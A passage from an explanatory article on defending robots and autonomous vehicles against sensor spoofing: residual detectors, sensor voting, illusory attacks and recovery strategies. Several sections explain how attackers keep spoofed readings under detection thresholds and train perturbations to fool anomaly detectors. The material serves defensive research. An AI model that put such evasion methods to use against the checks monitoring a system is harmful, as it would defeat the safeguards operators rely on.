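Lowering the limit to 0.4 metres would catch this drift within eight steps, but it would also cause many false alarms. If ordinary noise gives the residual a standard deviation of one metre, the residual exceeds 0.4 metres about 69% of the time when nothing is wrong, compared with 0.3% for a limit of three metres. Averaging the residuals works better. If they are independent, the average of 100 has a standard deviation of only 0.1 metres, so a constant residual of 0.5 metres is easy to detect. To avoid an alarm set at an average of 0.3 metres, the spoofer would have to slow the drift to 0.06 metres per step, but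 the error would still reach nearly 18 metres after 300 steps.

The test also misses errors that were there from the start, as with the corridor sensor that always reads two metres short. It works best when something changes abruptly, as when a reflected satellite signal appears at a street corner.

The filter in a drone's autopilot gradually learns a constant gyroscope error and subtracts it. Han and Kim's learned attacker exploits these corrections by repeatedly changing the false rotation so that the correction lags behind. The attacker evaded an advanced anomaly detector in 76% of its successful attacks.

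### Outvoting a false sensor

If two sensors measure the same quantity and disagree, at least one is wrong, but the controller can't tell which. With three independent sensors, the controller can use the two that agree and ignore the third, however large its error.

*Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) shows that the controller of a linear system can recover the true state despite k corrupted sensors if and only if the state stays observable after the removal of any 2k sensors. The state is observable if the remaining sensors' readings, taken over several steps, are enough to work it out.

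An example with four position sensors shows the reason for the factor of two. If two read ten metres and two read twelve, an attacker who controls two sensors could have produced these readings with the robot at either distance, so no calculation can determine which is correct. A fifth sensor would give the correct distance a majority, provided the attacker still controlled only two.

Whether a controller can correct a false reading also depends on what its sensors measure, not just on how many it has. A cart with two position sensors and ten speedometers can't correct a constant error in one position sensor. Without the two position sensors, the speedometers show how far the cart has moved but not where it started. Three position sensors and no speedometer would be enough to correct it, because any one of them gives the position directly and the speed from two successive readings.

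Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all linear systems can tolerate corrupted sensors as long as fewer than half are corrupted. "Almost all" is a mathematical term, meaning roughly that a system with randomly chosen numbers would have this property. Real machines are often exceptions because engineers choose sensors that each measure one thing, like the speedometers on the cart.

Identifying the corrupted sensors can also take a lot of computation. The most capable method searches for the smallest set of false sensors that would explain all the readings, and with 20 sensors there are about a million sets to consider. A faster method minimises the total size of the discrepancies, but it doesn't always tolerate as many false sensors. When several sensors each measure the same quantity once, the faster method gives the median of their readings.

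The condition places no limit on the size of the false readings, so it suits satellite spoofing, but it assumes that the same sensors stay corrupted and that the others are exact. With real noise, a state that is observable in theory may take too long to recover, as with the false rotation in Han and Kim's tests.

Fawzi and colleagues also prove that if any controller can stabilise a linear system despite false sensors, the state can be estimated despite them too. A designer can therefore build a reliable estimator first and pass its output to an ordinary controller. *Attack Resilient State Estimation for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Bezzo, Weimer and colleagues, 2014) uses redundant sensors to estimate the state of ground robots under attack, with a vehicle's cruise control as the case study. Such an estimator could also protect a learned policy that takes a position and a speed as inputs,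 but this approach is much harder to apply to a VLA model, because no simple formula connects the state to the pixels of an image.

### When one cause affects several sensors

Voting works only while most of the sensors are right. In fog, a car's camera and LiDAR may both miss a pedestrian whom the radar detects. Two of the three sensors then report an empty road, and the vote discards the radar's correct detection. With two sensors wrong, k in Fawzi and colleagues' terms is two, so the car would need five sensors that can each detect the pedestrian, including three that work in fog.

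A shared power supply can cause the same problem indoors. Suppose each of three sensors is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others. At least two are then wrong at once about 0.03% of the time. If a voltage drop also disturbs all three 0.2% of the time, the total rises to about 0.23%, nearly eight times as much. Making each sensor ten times as reliable would lower the total only to about 0.2%, because almost all of the remaining risk comes from the power supply.

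Sensor errors from a shared cause are most dangerous when they agree. If fog scatters readings at random, they may differ enough to raise an alarm. But three satellite receivers on the same roof will all accept the same counterfeit signal and report the same wrong position. A designer should count them as one sensor, because otherwise they can outvote a correct wheel counter.

### Attacks designed to look normal

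An attacker who controls every observation can make them all fit together. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, define how hard such an attack is to detect. Let τ be a sequence of observations and actions, P(τ) its probability in normal operation and P_ν(τ) its probability under attack. An attack is ε-illusory if it minimises the controller's return subject to

Σ_τ P(τ) ln[P(τ)/P_ν(τ)] ≤ ε.

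The left-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different the two distributions are. If it is zero, the controller's observations are statistically the same with and without the attack, and no test based on them can detect the attack better than chance. Franzmeyer and colleagues call such an attack a perfect illusory attack.

For example, a robot that should stop ten metres along a corridor starts half its trips at six metres and half at eight. The attacker swaps the two starting readings, then lets the reading rise by one metre whenever the robot moves forward. Both starting readings are still equally common and every later reading fits the robot's motion, but the robot stops at eight or twelve metres.

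An attacker who has to stay undetected can usually do less damage. In the paper's simplest example, a controller starts in situation A one time in three and in situation B otherwise. Always reporting the wrong situation lowers its expected return from 1 to 0, but it also makes A appear twice as often as it should. The perfect attack misreports A every time and B half the time, so both appear as often as they normally would, and the controller's expected return is 1/6.

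If ε is above zero, evidence of an attack builds up over many trips. Suppose the trips are independent and each contributes a divergence of 0.01. Any test that keeps both false alarms and missed attacks at 3% needs a total divergence of about 3.27, or at least 327 trips. A delivery company might record that many in a week, but the attack could cause a crash on the first trip.

The attackers were trained with reinforcement learning and a penalty on the divergence. The penalty's weight rose while the attack was too easy to detect and fell once the attack was within the limit. Calculating the divergence exactly is impractical, so the penalty used the squared gap between each false observation and the one that would normally follow from the previous false observation and the robot's action. In effect, this trained the attackers to keep the residual small.

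The researchers tested the attacks on four simulated tasks, including CartPole, where the controller balances a pole on a cart, and Pendulum, where it swings a pendulum upright. The ordinary attack was the learned adversary that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021, with the same limit on the size of each false reading. The detector had learned what normal runs look like, and the researchers set it to raise a false alarm in about 3% of them.

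| Task | Return without attack | Return under ordinary attack | Ordinary attacks detected | Return under illusory attack | Illusory attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 | −1,387 | 100% | −980 | 3.6% |
| CartPole | 500 | 9 | 100% | 11 | 3.7% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 | −1,644 | 100% | −241 | 0% |
| Hopper | 958 | −762 | 96% | −261 | 1.6% |

The detector found illusory attacks about as rarely as it raised false alarms. These attacks did almost as much damage as the ordinary attack in CartPole and about two-thirds as much in the other three tasks. The damage from perfect illusory attacks varied more between tasks, even though the attacker was allowed larger changes. They lowered the return from 500 to 30 in CartPole, but only from 958 to 679 in Hopper.

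These results probably overstate how hard the attacks are to detect, because the researchers tuned ε to this detector's sensitivity. In HalfCheetah, the detector never flagged an illusory attack but did flag 3% of normal runs, so the false observations may have been more regular than real ones. A detector that also checked for too little variation might catch them.

People did no better in a small study. Ten graduate-level students watched short videos of Pendulum and CartPole and marked those in which the system seemed different from the one in an introductory video. They marked 81% of the videos with the learned ordinary attack, 32% of those with an illusory attack and 34% of those with no attack. With so few participants, a modest difference between the last two rates remains possible, but a large one is unlikely.

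### A second channel that the attacker can't reach

An illusory attack makes the false observations consistent with one another, but they can't all match the true state. A single reading that the attacker doesn't control can therefore reveal the attack. If the door in the corridor has a contact switch, a robot that stops when its position reads ten metres should be pressing the switch. If the switch doesn't respond, either the position reading or the switch is wrong, and a designer with good reason to trust the switch can conclude that the position reading is false.

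The second channel can help even if it measures only part of the state. A sensor that reports only which floor the robot is on would reveal a false position on another floor, but the attacker could still falsify the position within the correct floor. The attack stays hidden only while the false observations are consistent with the trusted reading in the way true observations normally are. A second channel that better distinguishes between states therefore leaves the attacker fewer false observations that would go undetected.

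This is also why Franzmeyer and colleagues recommend protecting the hardware and observation channels as well as improving the software. In their experiments, robust training did little against large changes. Adversarial training improved performance under attack by only 8% on average.

### How much to trust an alarm

At a false-alarm rate of 3% per run, most alarms will be false if attacks are rare. Suppose an attacker targets one run in a thousand and the detector catches every attack. A thousand runs then produce about 31 alarms, of which 30 are false. If each alarm made the robot stop and wait for a technician, it would make about 30 unnecessary stops for every attack detected.

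The first response should therefore disrupt the controller's task as little as possible, such as slowing down or checking another sensor. If a drone makes an emergency landing after every alarm, attackers can also bring it down just by making their interference easy to detect.

### Dropping a sensor, going back, switching or stopping

Franzmeyer and colleagues count every detected attack as harmless in one of their measures. But a detected attack is harmless only if the robot has a safe response and enough time to use it. Research on such responses is fairly recent. *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found only 30 papers on recovery published from 2014 to 2023, while many more dealt with detection. It defines recovery as bringing the physical system back to a target condition, such as a car parked on the shoulder. In shallow recovery,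 the usual controller keeps working with corrected inputs. In deep recovery, a special-purpose controller takes over.

Dropping a false sensor is the simplest shallow method, but the robot first has to identify which sensor is false. If it drops the wrong one, it relies more heavily on the false one. Tutorial slides published by USENIX (2025) therefore put diagnosis between detection and recovery. A learned policy also needs training with missing inputs, or losing a sensor may disrupt it as much as the false reading did.

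If a robot can estimate when an attack began, it can restore a position estimate stored before then and update it using its remaining trusted sensors. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (Dash, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes DeLorean, a system that identifies the false sensors and recovers from stored states, even when an attacker corrupts several sensors at once.

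Slow drift makes it hard to identify when the attack began. If the alarm in the drift example sounds after 200 steps and the car restores its estimate from 20 steps earlier, that estimate is already wrong by nearly 18 metres. The correction also gets less reliable the longer the attack lasts. A drone that works out its position from an accelerometer with a constant error of 0.05 metres per second squared is wrong by 2.5 metres after ten seconds and by 90 metres after a minute.

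A fallback controller can be trained to follow the mission's rules during an attack, as well as to restore an estimate. *SpecGuard* (2024) uses reinforcement learning to train a recovery policy for autonomous vehicles, with a reward for following these rules while under attack. It also reconstructs the vehicle's state to reduce the errors the attack causes.

Stopping needs the least information and suits most robot arms. It is riskier for a car on a motorway. A drone can stop only by landing or hovering, and hovering depends on sensors, including the gyroscope that may be under attack.

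| Response | Sensor spoofing | Environmental interference | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the sensor | Works if other sensors can replace it | Works for a dirty lens, but not for fog that affects several sensors | Works if the robot can manage without the camera |
| Return to a stored estimate | Works for a short attack with a known start | Works for a short loss of signal, as in a tunnel | Helps against brief image noise, but not a patch that stays in view |
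| Switch to a fallback controller | Works if the fallback doesn't use the spoofed sensor | Works if the fallback has usable readings | Often works, because the attacker designed the perturbation for another policy |
| Stop | Works where stopping is safe | Works where stopping is safe | Works where stopping is safe, unless the attacker wants the robot to stop |

Most of these entries are based on how the responses work rather than on tests on real machines. The USENIX slides describe large-scale experiments with physical attacks as impractical, partly because operating the equipment takes expertise.

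### Working out where an attacker is steering

Once a robot has detected an attack, knowing what the attacker wants may help. According to a project description from CPS-VO, an online community for research on computer-controlled physical systems, security research has concentrated on detecting attacks and has rarely studied their consequences or intent. *An IRL Approach for Cyber-Physical Attack Intention Prediction and Recovery* (Elnaggar and Bezzo, 2018) uses inverse reinforcement learning, with the attacker in place of the usual expert, to infer the attacker's goal from how the vehicle is being diverted.

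In a simple example, an attacker has pushed a drone ten metres off course, towards landing site A. Site B is far away at 60 degrees to that direction, so the same movement has brought the drone only about five metres closer to it. The defender assumes that the attacker chooses each one-metre push with a probability proportional to e^(0.5g), where g is the number of metres the push brings the drone closer to the attacker's target. If both sites were equally likely at first, A is now about 12 times (e^2.5) as likely as B to be the target, which gives it a probability of 92%. The defender could then send someone to site A or steer the drone away from it.

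The calculation needs the drone's true path. The spoofed readings show where the attacker wants the drone to appear to be, so the defender again needs a second channel. The calculation also needs a list of possible targets that includes the real one. *Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies intrusions into computer networks, criticises earlier work for assuming that the attacker's intent belongs to a known set. If the attacker in the example wanted to send the drone to a third site beyond A, the defender would still conclude that A was the target.

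The method would infer a goal even from environmental interference, which has none. If a stray magnetic field pushes a drone off course, the calculation will favour whichever site lies in that direction as the attacker's target. The defender should therefore rule out natural causes first.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can also help detect spoofing. Yang, Ying and colleagues use maximum-entropy IRL to learn how people normally drive, then look for position data that don't fit. Spoofed positions that cut across a pavement would stand out, but so might a genuine swerve to avoid a child. A slow spoofed drift that follows real lanes could look normal.

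An attacker may also hide the goal by steering towards B first and turning to A at the last moment. *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats this as a game in which the attacker knows the defender is trying to infer the reward. The paper's example is computer security, but a spoofer who expects to be watched has the same reason to mislead the defender.

A more cautious defender can plan for every place the vehicle might end up instead of guessing the attacker's target. The poster *Online Malicious Intent Inference for Safe CPS Operations under Cyber attacks* (2015) describes a system that uses residuals to detect inconsistencies, calculates which states the vehicle could reach under the attack, and then changes the plan. The filter from the drift example limits how far the vehicle can be misled, because an attacker can push the position estimate off by at most 0.6 metres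 per step without triggering its three-metre alarm. A car on a road 20 metres from a cliff would therefore need to check its position against a trusted landmark at least every 33 steps.
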